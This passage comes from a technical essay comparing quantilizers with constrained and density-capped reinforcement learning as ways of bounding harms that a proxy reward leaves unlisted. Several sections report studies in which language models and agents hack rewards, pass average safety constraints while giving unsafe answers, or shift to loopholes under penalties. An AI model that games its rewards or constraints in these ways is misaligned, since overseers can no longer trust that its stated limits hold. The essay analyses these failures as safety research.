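The second case depends on the dynamics. Suppose low-mileage engines are noisier while being run in. Keeping one incurs no replacement cost, but once it wears out, the only way to get another is to replace it. A low-mileage engine lasts $1/0.55 \approx 1.82$ discounted months on average, so $V = 1.82$ for low mileage and 0 for high mileage. A replacement provides a low-mileage engine a month later, so $\lambda = 0.9 \times 1.82 \approx 1.64$. The bound is then $0.1 \times 1.82 + 1.64 \times 0.2 \approx 0.509$. The first term is the noise from the initial engine, and the second is the noise from the replacements that the budget covers.

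The budget does nothing for the third cost, since a mechanic runs worn engines by not replacing them. The best price is 0.

In a one-step problem, the terms in $V$ reduce to a number $v$, and the condition becomes $c(a) \le \sum_i \lambda_i c_i(a) + v$. If only D has a budget among the four actions, and the unlisted cost is 1 for taking C, then $v$ must be at least 1. The bound is then 1, which rules out no policy. The agent in the table took C 90% of the time, rather than always, because D was worth more, and with another utility function it might have taken C every time. With both budgets, an unlisted cost of 1 for C and 3 for D has an expected value of at most $0.5 + 3 \times 0.1 = 0.8$. This is ten times the base policy's 0.08, the same bound the quantilizer guarantees.

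To calculate the bound for a particular cost, someone has to name that cost, and they could then add it to the list. The inequality is more useful for judging a list as a whole. A designer can look for states and actions where every listed cost is zero and work out how long an agent could stay there, since any harm it does there doesn't count toward any constraint.

### The promise is an average

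Even for the listed costs, a CMDP limits only the expected value. *Safe RLHF* (2023), for example, applies such a constraint to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a language model on people's judgments. It learns a reward from judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost from judgments of harmfulness, then maximizes the reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold. The paper starts from the requirement that every response be safe, but because that is hard to guarantee, it limits the average cost instead.

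*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can satisfy a constraint on average cost while many of its responses are unsafe. A response counts as unsafe if its learned cost is above zero, and very safe responses can have negative costs. If a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is below zero and the model passes, although the second answer is unsafe. The paper calls this safety compensation. One experiment started with a model whose average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer.

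The duality result can bound how often responses have a cost of 5, using an unlisted cost that is 1 for those responses and 0 for all others. If the safest responses have a cost of −10 and the threshold is 0, the best bound still allows two out of three responses to have a cost of 5. But if costs are never negative, a budget of $d$ limits the share of responses with a cost of $x$ or more to $d/x$, because the exchange rate is $1/x$ and no allowance is necessary. A budget of 0.1 would then let at most 2% of responses have a cost of 5 or more. Peng and colleagues' remedy restores this kind of bound by counting every negative cost as zero.

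The quantilizer's bound also limits an average cost. But we can define a non-negative cost that is 1 when a response costs at least $x$ and 0 otherwise, and its average is the frequency of such responses, so the bound limits that frequency too. If 0.1% of the base policy's responses are that bad, at most 1% of a 0.1-quantilizer's responses are. This holds for every $x$ at once and for every way of measuring the harm.

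An average over many steps can also hide a single disaster. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studies constraints on the highest cost along the agent's path. It finds that a Lagrangian penalty can then fail to recover the best policy, even in an MDP with two states. The highest cost is not a weighted sum of occupancy frequencies, so the problem is no longer the linear programme that helps make CMDPs convenient to solve.

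The linear programme also assumes that the costs are known exactly, whereas a learning agent has to estimate them. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) compared two algorithms' cost estimates with the true costs over 1,000 episodes and found the estimates consistently too low. An agent trying to reduce its cost favours the actions with the lowest estimates, and some of those estimates are low only because of error. The agent then exceeds its budget even though its estimated cost is within it. Achiam and colleagues' algorithm has a limit on how far one update can exceed a budget, but that limit grows roughly with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it is large when the agent plans far ahead.

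An estimate can also miss a constrained cost altogether, so that the agent behaves as if the cost had no constraint. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with one safe action, one unsafe action and a budget of zero. The agent learns from a model of its environment, and the model's data contain no instance of the rare harmful event. Each real violation raises the penalty on predicted cost, but the model predicts the same cost for both actions, so a higher penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer the safe one.

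### Whether limits are easier to write

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained learning only moves the difficulty from writing a reward to writing constraints. Work on CMDPs gives this objection some support. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats the constraint as unknown and learns the cost function from people's preferences. Researchers would have little need for such a method if people could easily write the constraints down.

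Defenders of constraints usually compare them with a fixed penalty, where the designer subtracts each cost from the reward with a weight chosen in advance. Ramirez and colleagues argue that such a weight has no meaning of its own, because it depends on the units of the reward and of all the other costs. A limit is in the same units as the cost it limits. In their example, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Finding an acceptable penalty weight took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can reach the target in one. They also point out that relaxing a limit is a visible decision, whereas lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning.

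*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) adds that a constraint means the same thing however many others there are. In its example, a classifier must find 80% of the true cases in India, and this requirement doesn't change if the designers add a hundred more for other places. Achiam and colleagues likewise find it more convenient to state a reward and constraints separately, especially for robots that work near people.

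The four-action example supports the defenders on this point. "Take D at most a tenth of the time" is easy to state and check, while the corresponding penalty of 6 depends on the utilities of both C and D, and small errors in it change the policy completely. But the argument assumes that someone has already identified the harm. Ramirez and colleagues argue only for explicit, non-negotiable requirements, and their argument doesn't help a designer notice that C needs a limit too. Laidlaw and colleagues are right about that part of the problem, which a CMDP does not solve.

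Separate limits can also conflict. If a manager limits both replacements and the running of worn engines to 0.1, no policy meets both limits, even though each looks reasonable alone. With replacements limited to 0.1, the mechanic has to run a worn engine at least 55% of the time. A quantilizer can't face such a conflict, because the base policy always satisfies the cost-agnostic bound.

A CMDP can, however, limit listed harms in ways that a quantilizer cannot. If the designers learn that D is dangerous and set a budget of 0.001, the agent takes D a tenth as often as the base policy and C the rest of the time, for an expected utility of 4.006. A quantilizer takes D at least as often as the base policy does, whatever the value of $q$, because D has the highest utility. To make the quantilizer avoid D, the designers would have to change the utility function or the base policy, which also requires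 specifying D. A budget needs no base policy, so a regulator can also set a budget for a new kind of machine that nobody has operated, or for a task where the existing behaviour is too harmful to serve as a standard.

A designer can also combine a list of constrained costs with a base policy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the Safe RLHF objective as having one budget for harmfulness and a penalty on KL divergence from a reference model. The budget covers the harms that human judges labelled. Only the KL penalty limits harms unrelated to those labels, and it does not impose a density cap.

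### Experiments on constrained training

To test the CMDP's weakness directly, one would train an agent under a budget, confirm that it met the budget, and then measure a harm the budget did not cover. Agnihotri's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, comes closest. In one task, a simulated robot navigates among hazards and pillars, with a cost limit of 10 for the hazards and 25 for the pillars. Agnihotri trained the robot with both limits, and also with only one of the two costs in the objective while recording both. The thesis presents this comparison as learning curves, without giving figures for the ignored cost or discussing it, so it offers a design for the experiment more than a measurement of how large the problem is.

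There seems to be no published equivalent for language models. Studies of constrained language-model training tend to measure the harm that they constrain. Peng and colleagues, for example, count unsafe responses with the same cost function that defines their constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) strengthens Safe RLHF by requiring high confidence that the trained model meets its cost limit, but it does not extend the guarantee to other costs. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) argues, but does not show experimentally, that an agent can satisfy all of its safety constraints and still exploit a faulty reward.

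Two studies from 2026 give indirect evidence, although both use penalties instead of budgets. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained language models in simulated rule systems, where breaking a rule brought penalties such as −10 for removed content and −100 for a suspended account. The researchers multiplied the penalties by factors from 0 to 20 and left everything else unchanged. They conclude that as long as the rules still leave some reward available, the search shifts towards loopholes that comply with the modified rules. The four-action example would predict this, since a larger penalty on D only makes C more attractive.

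*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tries to extend the list as training goes on. Its method, Dynalize, looks for undesirable patterns in a model's responses and adds penalties for them. In tests on clinical counselling and creative writing without the penalties, patterns that the reward model favoured spread to most responses, and even to the model's written reasoning, which the reward model did not score. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and the responses were better. Retraining the reward model on the discovered patterns did not solve the problem, and its accuracy on test data rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%.

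An evolving list is a practical way to handle harms that appear early and often. But Dynalize can detect a pattern only once it appears in the model's responses, so the harm has to happen before anyone can penalize it. That may be acceptable for bad habits in creative writing, but a rare and severe harm may first appear after training has ended.

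## Rewriting the quantilizer's promise as a set of constraints

A designer with a base policy can limit in advance how often the agent takes each action, whether or not anyone suspects the action is harmful. In a finite MDP, this requires one constraint for each state-action pair. The resulting CMDP gives the quantilizer's protection against every additive cost, meaning any cost that is a sum of per-step costs.

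### One budget for every state and action

For each pair $(s,a)$, put a cost on the list that is 1 when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. This indicator cost only counts visits, so its expected value is the occupancy $\mu_\pi(s,a)$. Set its budget to the base policy's occupancy divided by $q$. The CMDP's linear programme is then

$$\max_{\mu}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to the flow equations and} \quad 0 \le \mu(s,a) \le \frac{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}{q}.$$

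The last inequality is the density cap, with occupancies in place of action probabilities. As in the one-step proof, multiplying both sides by any cost function $c \ge 0$ and summing over all pairs gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]/q$, even for costs nobody listed.

The bounds on unlisted costs in an ordinary CMDP included an allowance $V(s)$ for harm that the agent could do at no listed cost. Here the allowance is zero because every pair is on the list. Conversely, as in the one-step case, a policy that exceeds a cap violates the bound, because each indicator is an additive cost. This CMDP therefore allows exactly those policies that satisfy the cost-agnostic bound for additive costs.

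The base policy always meets these budgets, since $q$ is at most 1. Caps from other sources may be impossible to meet. De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, add caps on state-action frequencies to an MDP's linear programme. They point out that the caps must add up to at least 1, but that even then the dynamics may leave no policy that meets them all. The manager who limited both replacements and worn engines to 0.1 had this problem.

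Suppose the mechanic's employer now gives the agent a proxy utility that counts only replacements, each with a reward of $-1$. With $q = 1/2$, every cap is twice the mechanic's occupancy.

| State and action | Mechanic | Cap | Never replace | Best policy within the caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mileage, keep | 0.550 | 1.100 | 0.182 | 0.410 |
| Low mileage, replace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High mileage, keep | 0.225 | 0.450 | 0.818 | 0.450 |
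| High mileage, replace | 0.225 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.140 |

Without caps, the agent would never replace an engine. The cap on running worn engines rules this out, although worn engines do not appear in the proxy utility. The best policy within the caps replaces a worn engine with probability 0.237, about half as often as the mechanic does by flipping a coin. Two of the four caps have no effect. One is above 1, and the other limits scrapping worn engines, which no policy can do more than 0.310 of the time.

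When the base policy chooses evenly among 1,000 actions, three budgets are far too few to imitate a 0.1-quantilizer. Each budget adds at most one action to the optimal policy, and the density cap requires at least 100 actions, so at least 99 budgets are needed. All 1,000 caps on the full list are needed, because if one is missing, an agent whose utility is highest for that action can take it every time.

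The list of caps is long, but it grows no faster than the problem. The linear programme already has one unknown for each state and action, and each cap is an upper limit on one unknown. Writing the caps doesn't require thinking of any harms, since they all come from the base policy's frequencies and a single number $q$.

### The multipliers as a worst-case cost

Each cap has a Lagrange multiplier, so the multipliers together attach a non-negative number to every state and action. That is the definition of a cost function. Writing $c$ for this function, the dual of the linear programme is

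$$\min_{c \ge 0}\ \Big\{\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[r - c] + \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]\Big\}.$$

This describes a game in which an adversary charges the agent a cost $c$ but must refund $1/q$ times the base policy's expected cost. The adversary loses by charging for any state-action pair that the agent visits less than $1/q$ times as often as the base policy, so in the solution every such pair has zero cost. De Cooman and Suykens prove this property for general density limits. The agent's expected cost then equals the refund, so the policy reaches the cost-agnostic bound for this cost function.

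In the engine example, the worst-case cost is 0.379 for each month of running a worn engine, and zero for everything else. With this cost, keeping and replacing a worn engine are equally good for the agent. The multiplier also gives the value of relaxing the cap, so allowing 0.01 more use of worn engines would save 0.0038 in replacements.

The worst case is the harm that the proxy utility most encourages, which may be unrelated to the actual harm. A designer also can't calculate it once and replace all the caps with a single constraint on it, because that constraint can reduce utility just as much without giving the same protection. In the four-action example, where the base policy takes C 5% and D 1% of the time, the multipliers are 2 for C and 8 for D. The base policy's expected cost is $0.05 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 8 = 0.18$, so the bound at $q = 0.1$ is 1.8. A CMDP with this single budget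 has a best expected utility of 3.8, the same as the quantilizer's. But one of its optimal policies takes D 22.5% of the time, which is 22.5 times the base rate, and B otherwise.

Penalties for departing from a reference policy have a similar interpretation. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) shows that such a penalty is equivalent to a game in which an adversary changes the reward and is penalized for the change. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) establishes the same kind of duality for a broader class of objectives. The form of the policy's penalty determines the adversary's penalty. With density caps, the adversary's penalty is $1/q$ times the base policy's expected cost.

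### Kosoy's game against an unknown penalty

Vanessa Kosoy arrived at a multi-step quantilizer by starting from the game. Her agent receives a reward $R(s)$ in each state, and an unknown penalty $P(s) \ge 0$ reduces it. The only information about the penalty is that its expected value under the base policy is at most 1. A number $\eta > 0$ converts the penalty into units of reward. A policy is quantilal if it maximizes

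$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R - \eta P] \quad \text{over penalties with } \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[P] \le 1.$$

One option is to set $\eta$ to the average amount by which the proxy utility overstates the true utility under the base policy. It then has the same role as $k$ in the one-step game.

Write $\mu_\pi(s)$ for the total occupancy of state $s$ over all actions. As in the one-step game, the adversary does best to put the whole penalty on the state where the ratio $\mu_\pi(s)/\mu_{\text{base}}(s)$ is largest, and the agent's expected penalty then equals that ratio. A quantilal policy therefore maximizes

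$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \eta\,\exp D_\infty(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}), \qquad D_\infty = \ln \max_s \frac{\mu_\pi(s)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s)}.$$

$D_\infty$, the Rényi divergence of infinite order, measures how far one distribution departs from another by the logarithm of the largest ratio of their probabilities. The exponential cancels the logarithm, so the agent's penalty is $\eta$ times that ratio.

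Kosoy first allows policies that depend on the whole history, then shows that the agent doesn't need them. A best policy exists because the set of all policies is compact and the objective can't suddenly drop at the limit of a sequence of policies. For each state and step, Kosoy averages this policy's action probabilities over all histories that reach that state at that step. The result is a Markov policy, which depends only on the state and the step. It visits every state at every step as often as the original did, so its reward and worst penalty are the same. If each step's weight is a constant fraction of the previous step's, a second average, over steps, removes the dependence on the step, leaving a stationary policy.

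Unlike optimal policies in ordinary MDPs, quantilal policies sometimes have to randomize and can depend on the starting state. They can depend on the starting state because the base policy's frequencies do, and those frequencies determine which penalties are possible.

The minimax step makes the problem easy to compute. As stated, the agent moves first and the adversary responds. The expected payoff is linear in the penalty and linear in the agent's mixture of deterministic policies, so Sion's minimax theorem allows the adversary to move first without changing the value of the game. Against a fixed penalty, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with reward $R - \eta P$. Its value satisfies

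$$V(s) \ge (1-\gamma)\big(R(s) - \eta P(s)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

The unknowns $V$ and $P$ are never multiplied together, so a single linear programme can minimize the expected value of $V$ at the start, subject to these inequalities and the limits on $P$. Solving it gives the guaranteed value in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

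The solution does not immediately give the policy, because the agent is usually indifferent between several actions against the worst penalty, and only some mixtures of them are safe. Kosoy's first algorithm forced the agent to take one action in one state with at least a given probability and recomputed the value. If the value fell, the probability was too high. Repeating this search for each state-action pair in turn gave a policy of any desired accuracy. A few inequalities from the flow equations, which describe exactly which state frequencies a policy can produce, make the search unnecessary. Kosoy (2018) uses these equations in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* to show that an exact solution also takes only polynomial time. One can then maximize $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \eta t$ directly, with $t$ as an extra unknown, subject to the constraint that no state's occupancy exceeds $t$ times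 the base policy's.

Kosoy's penalties depend only on states, so they don't account for harms that depend on which action the agent takes. The mechanic has a worn engine 45% of the time, and runs it half of that time and replaces it the other half. An agent that never replaces anything has a worn engine 81.8% of the time, only 1.82 times as often. With $q = 1/2$, caps on states alone would allow this policy, even though it runs a worn engine 3.64 times as often as the mechanic. A designer can fix this by applying the same formula to the occupancies of state-action pairs, or by enlarging each state to include the previous state and action.

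### The same trade-off with a penalty or a cap

Let $F(t)$ be the highest expected reward within caps of $t$ times the base policy's occupancies. The capped problem computes $F(t)$ at $t = 1/q$, while the penalized problem maximizes $F(t) - \eta t$ over $t$. $F$ is concave, so each equal increase in $t$ adds at most as much reward as the one before. Therefore, for every $t$, there is a penalty weight $\eta$ that makes $t$ an optimal choice, and the two forms have the same set of efficient trade-offs between reward and the worst-case ratio.

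A designer may still find one form much easier to use. With penalties on state-action pairs, the engine example has $F(t) = -0.310 + 0.0853\,t$, a straight line, for $t$ from 1 to 3.64. If $\eta$ is below 0.0853, the agent never replaces an engine, and if $\eta$ is above it, the agent copies the mechanic. The policy for $q = 1/2$ is optimal only when $\eta$ is exactly 0.0853, and then every other point on the line is equally good. Designers can easily select that policy with a cap. The penalty form is more natural when they can estimate how much hidden harm the base policy does, since they can then calculate how far to depart from it.

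In one step, the best policy within the caps was the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution. This doesn't hold over several steps, because a policy can't choose its occupancies independently. In the engine example, running a low-mileage engine and running a worn one have the highest rewards and a combined base occupancy of 0.775. Taking the top half of the base distribution would give an occupancy of 0.710 to running low-mileage engines, 0.290 to running worn ones and zero to replacements. No policy has these occupancies, because engines are worn 0.818 of the time if they are never replaced. The flow equations require the agent to make some low-reward replacements to get back to the high-reward states.

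Quantilizing separately in each state does not solve the problem either. De Cooman and Suykens also study caps on the probability of an action given the state. With $q = 1/2$, such a cap lets the agent double the mechanic's 50% chance of keeping a worn engine, so it can keep every one. Those engines are still there the next month, so the extra wear accumulates to 3.64 times the mechanic's. The bound concerns total frequencies, which depend on how often the agent reaches a state as well as on what it does there.

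### Density-constrained reinforcement learning

Researchers in control engineering developed the same constraints for a different purpose. *Duality between density function and value function* (Chen and Ames, 2019) shows how to limit the density of states directly when the dynamics are known, for example to keep a robot out of an area or keep traffic below a road's capacity. *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Chen and Fan, 2021) extends this to agents that learn from experience. Its density $\rho(s)$ is the unnormalized state occupancy, which can have both a minimum and a maximum at each state.

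The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning method on the modified reward $r(s,a) + \sigma_-(s) - \sigma_+(s)$, where $\sigma_-$ is a bonus for states visited too rarely and $\sigma_+$ a penalty for states visited too often.
2. Run the policy and estimate its density.
3. Raise $\sigma_+(s)$ in proportion to the excess where the density is above its maximum, and lower it, though never below zero, where the density is under the maximum. Do the reverse for $\sigma_-(s)$ and the minimum.

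The algorithm stops when the density is within its limits and only states exactly at a limit have a bonus or penalty. The final penalties are the multipliers of the caps, so it finds the worst-case cost function by trial and error.

These updates can make the agent swing between extremes, as in the four-action example. The mechanic's replacement would keep every worn engine while the penalty is below 0.379 and replace every one while it is above. Qin and colleagues' convergence theorem avoids this by assuming that the objective, written as a minimization, is strongly convex, so each set of penalties has a single best response. Expected reward is linear in the occupancies and therefore not strongly convex, so they suggest adding a term that makes it so. With strong convexity, small errors in training the policy lead to correspondingly small errors in the penalties.

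Qin and colleagues say that a CMDP budget is a special case of a density constraint, because expected cost is a weighted sum of densities. This is correct for density constraints in general, but they state their problem with a separate limit for each state, which cannot express a budget on a sum. They also say that costs and budgets can't replace density limits in general. A designer could write a separate constraint for each state, with a cost of 1 per visit to that state, but covering every state would take a very large number of constraints, or infinitely many if the state space is continuous. In a finite MDP this objection is only about computation, since these indicator costs express the density limits exactly. Their own algorithm also stores a multiplier for every state, but it avoids training a separate value function (an estimate of future cost) for each one.

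In the main experiment by Qin and colleagues, electric vehicles drove through a map of Manhattan with 1,024 intersections and 137 charging stations. The vehicles had to avoid both running low on energy and crowding the stations, which conflict because charging for longer stores more energy but also occupies a station for longer. The researchers compared their density method with three algorithms for CMDPs, including the one by Achiam and colleagues, over ten trials. All four methods kept the energy above its threshold, but only the density method kept the stations within their limits. It also earned the highest reward. The other algorithms needed the density limits converted into limits on expected cost, so the comparison partly depends on how well that conversion worked.

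In a smaller experiment, Qin and colleagues compared their updates with a random search for good multipliers, allowing each method 600 seconds. Delivery vans had to visit every service point with at least a given density. With 10 service points and a required density of 0.1, their method took 1.35 seconds and the search took 163.69. With 100 points and a required density of 0.5, their method took 153.86 seconds and the search found no solution. Their method succeeded in all nine settings, and the search succeeded in six. These tests involved minimum densities, but the updates for maximum densities have the same form. The method does not guarantee that the agent stays within its limits during training. Qin and colleagues saw occasional violations in the early iterations, when an agent learning in the real world could do harm.

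The designer chooses the limits in this work based on known requirements, such as a charging station's capacity or the need to keep a motor from overheating. These limits protect against the problems the designer had in mind. With $\rho_{\max}(s) = \rho_{\text{base}}(s)/q$, the same algorithm would approximate the quantilizer's protection against costs that depend on states, but Qin and colleagues do not use this setting.

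De Cooman and Suykens extend the method to state-action pairs and combine it with other constraints, and the designer again sets the limits. They test it on two small problems. In the first, an agent crossing a grid beside a cliff learns to avoid two squares labelled unstable, where the researchers cap the density at a very small number. In the second, an agent has to swing up a pendulum while staying out of one quarter of the possible angles and speeds. It learns to swing up on the other side, but it still visits the forbidden quarter sometimes because the pendulum sometimes starts there. Caps from a base policy would have allowed for these visits automatically, since the base policy faces the same starting states.

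Some later methods replace the caps with softer limits. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) handles density limits by subtracting a multiple of the squared excess from the reward. This makes the problem easier to analyse, but the squared penalty is close to zero just above the cap, so the best policy goes somewhat over it. In the four-action example, with a penalty of 100 times the squared excess, the agent takes D 14% of the time instead of 10%. Any unlisted harm from D can then be 14 times the base policy's, and the excess is largest for the actions with the highest multipliers.

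Density limits also cannot directly express conditional rules. *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies constraints that apply only if another condition holds. To compare against Qin and colleagues' method, the paper had to run that method on the two halves of each rule separately.

### Adding constraints as the agent breaks them

If there are too many caps to handle at once, the designer can begin with none and add them as needed. In the four-action example, the designer would add the cap on D first and then the cap on C. The agent then meets all four caps, although the programme contains only two of them. The policy has the full cost-agnostic guarantee, since what matters is whether it meets the caps and not whether anyone wrote them all down. (With a different utility function, the procedure might have to add different caps.)

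*Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach for problems with infinitely many constraints. Each constraint has an index $y$, such as a location on a map, and the algorithm searches for the index whose constraint the current policy violates most. It adds that constraint, solves the linear programme again, and repeats these steps until the largest violation is small enough.

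One of the paper's examples closely resembles a quantilizer. An agent chooses which of several sewage outfalls to use, and each outfall pollutes every point in the region, with less pollution further away. The limit at each point is $1+\Delta$ times the pollution that a given target distribution over outfalls would cause. These limits have the same form as the cost-agnostic bound, with the target distribution as the base policy and $1/q = 1+\Delta$. They cover a continuum of costs but not every cost, because each one must depend on distance in the same way.

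When both used nine constraints, the method produced much smaller violations than a fixed grid of locations. It was also faster for a given accuracy, even though it solved several linear programmes, because adding one constraint to a solved programme takes little extra work. In a second example, a ship had to avoid polluting a protected area. A grid of 1,000 constraints did not lead to an acceptable route, but a version of the method for neural networks found one.

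Zhang and colleagues' theory is less favourable than their experiments. Their bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the dimension of the index, and they acknowledge that by this measure the method is no better than a grid. The theory also assumes that costs and limits change gradually with the index. Indicator costs for single states do not, because even neighbouring states have entirely separate indicators, so the guarantee does not extend to full cost-agnostic protection in a continuous space.

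### Estimating the caps

In a continuous space, a single state usually has zero probability, so the caps have to apply to densities instead. Qin and colleagues estimate these with kernels, which spread each observed visit over nearby states. This makes estimation possible but hides concentrated behaviour. Suppose the base policy spreads its time evenly over a line of length 10, so its density is 0.1 everywhere. The agent spends 10% of its time in an interval of length 0.01, where its density is 10, and avoids the surrounding area. A cost confined to that interval would be a hundred times higher for the agent than for the base policy, but an estimate that averages over a window of length 1 gives both a density of 0.1 there. A smoothed cap therefore protects only against costs that change little within the window.

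Even with finitely many states, estimates are poor for states and actions that are rare under the base policy. Suppose an action has a base probability of one in 10,000 and the designers have recorded 10,000 independent decisions. The action is missing from the record 37% of the time, so its estimated cap is zero and the agent may never take it. It appears at least twice 26% of the time, which makes the cap at least twice as high as it should be. Among 1,000 such actions, about 19 appear at least four times. If the hidden harm lies in those actions, the agent could cause four times as much of it as the true bound allows.

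These errors do less damage if the harm is unrelated to them. The frequencies in a record are correct on average, so for any cost function fixed before the record exists, the agent's expected cost averaged over all possible records still satisfies the bound. A single record does not guarantee the bound for every cost function at once. If the designers know that their estimates never exceed the true frequencies by more than a factor of $1+\delta$, they can recover the full guarantee by using $q(1+\delta)$ instead of $q$. No such factor exists if a model of human behaviour gives some probability to actions no human would take.

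Estimating the caps also removes the guarantee that some policy can satisfy them. If every policy occasionally enters a rare state, such as a sudden breakdown, and the record happens not to contain it, the estimated cap on that state is zero and the linear programme has no solution. The designers then have to allow some minimum frequency for unseen states, which they must choose by judgment because the base policy does not supply it.

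A learning agent must also estimate its own occupancies, which change as it learns. De Cooman and Suykens recommend updating the density estimates faster than the policy, since otherwise the penalties are based on the agent's past behavior. The penalties need to change fast enough that the agent doesn't spend many iterations over its limits, but not so fast that training becomes unstable.

Some methods estimate the ratio of two occupancies without estimating each one separately. They can use data from the base policy to predict the occupancy of a policy that nobody has run, but only where the data cover what that policy would do. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) proves how quickly such estimates improve for a fixed policy, under conditions on coverage and on the function class used to represent the ratio. A policy that seeks out unusual states is most likely to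 violate the coverage condition.

*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) handles missing coverage by following the new policy only until it first takes an action that the data do not support. With 10,000 data points, the median error was 0.032 for this method, 1.154 for the standard method, and 0.626 when all ratios above 20 were cut off. The comparison favours the new method, because error is measured relative to the frequencies up to the stopping point, which the other two methods do not try to estimate. It still shows that cutting off large ratios is a poor substitute for detecting where the data end. With full coverage, the new and standard methods did about equally well. The frequencies left out are also informative for a quantilizer, because they measure how much of its time a policy would spend after leaving the behaviour in the data. When the data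 cover everything the base policy ever does, a policy within the caps never leaves that behaviour.

The reported error is an average over the data, but the cost-agnostic bound depends on the largest ratio. An average error of 0.032 could include an error of 32 on one data point in a thousand. If the estimated ratio is too low by that much, the agent could take a rare and harmful action more than 32 times as often as the base policy while appearing to stay close to it.

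## Costs that depend on several steps together

Caps on the occupancy measure limit every additive cost, but some harms depend on a combination of steps. Suppose an engine leaks oil in its tenth consecutive month of running worn. Under the coin-tossing mechanic, about 0.1% of engines that wear out leak, because the coin must come up "keep" ten times in a row. The best policy within the caps at $q = 1/2$ keeps a worn engine with probability 0.763 each month, so 6.7% of worn engines reach the tenth month. That policy runs worn engines twice as often as the mechanic does, which the caps allow, but it causes about 51 times as many leaks.

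When the agent acts over time, "every cost" can therefore mean either every additive cost or every cost on whole histories, of which additive costs are a special case. A history $h$ is the complete record of states and actions over $T$ steps, and a history cost $C(h) \ge 0$ can penalize any feature of that record, including ten engines kept in a row.

### Three places for the density cap

A one-step problem has only one distribution to cap. Over several steps, a designer can cap the probability of each action in each state, the occupancy measure, or the probability of each whole history.

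| What the cap limits | Condition | Costs held to $1/q$ times the base policy's |
|---|---|---|
| Each action choice | $\pi(a \mid s) \le \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)/q$ | Harm from one choice, once the agent is in that state |
| Occupancy measure | $\mu_\pi(s,a) \le \mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)/q$ | Every additive cost |
| Whole history | $P_\pi(h) \le P_{\text{base}}(h)/q$ | Every history cost |

The one-step proof applies to histories if each history is treated as an action. A history cap also implies the occupancy cap, because the discounted number of visits to a state-action pair is a history cost. The occupancy cap does not imply a history cap, as the oil leaks show.

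A history cap does not imply a cap on each choice. If the agent enters a state a tenth as often as the base policy does, a history cap with $q = 1/2$ lets it take an action there with up to twenty times the base policy's probability.

Both policies face the same environment, so the transition probabilities cancel when one compares them on a history:

$$\frac{P_\pi(h)}{P_{\text{base}}(h)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

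where $h_t$ is the history up to the choice of $a_t$. If every factor is at most $1/q$, the product can still be as large as $(1/q)^T$. An agent that keeps departing from the base policy by a constant factor will eventually break the history cap, whatever the value of $q$.

### How caps on single steps compound

Suppose an agent can pass through three linked states, and in each one the base policy takes a drifting action with probability 0.1. Three drifts in a row lead to a bad state, and any other action leads back to safety. The base policy therefore reaches the bad state with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$. If drifting has the highest proxy utility in each state, an agent that quantilizes every choice at $q = 0.5$ drifts with probability 0.2 each time and reaches the bad state with probability $0.2^3 = 0.008$. Doubling the probability of drifting at each step has multiplied the probability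 of reaching the bad state by eight. With ten linked states, the factor would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

An occupancy cap with the same $q$ limits arrivals to 0.002, because arriving at a state is an additive cost. The agent can then double its drifting in one of the three states if it copies the base policy in the other two. To get the same limit by capping each choice equally, the designer could allow a factor of only 1.26 per step. Over 100 linked states the factor would be 1.007, which leaves the agent almost no freedom. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on differences in action choices can fail for a similar reason.

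Additive costs do not compound if the steps are independent games. Each game's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the base policy's, so the total expected cost over any number of games is also at most $1/q$ times the base policy's total. Drifting does compound, because each choice changes how often the agent faces the next one.

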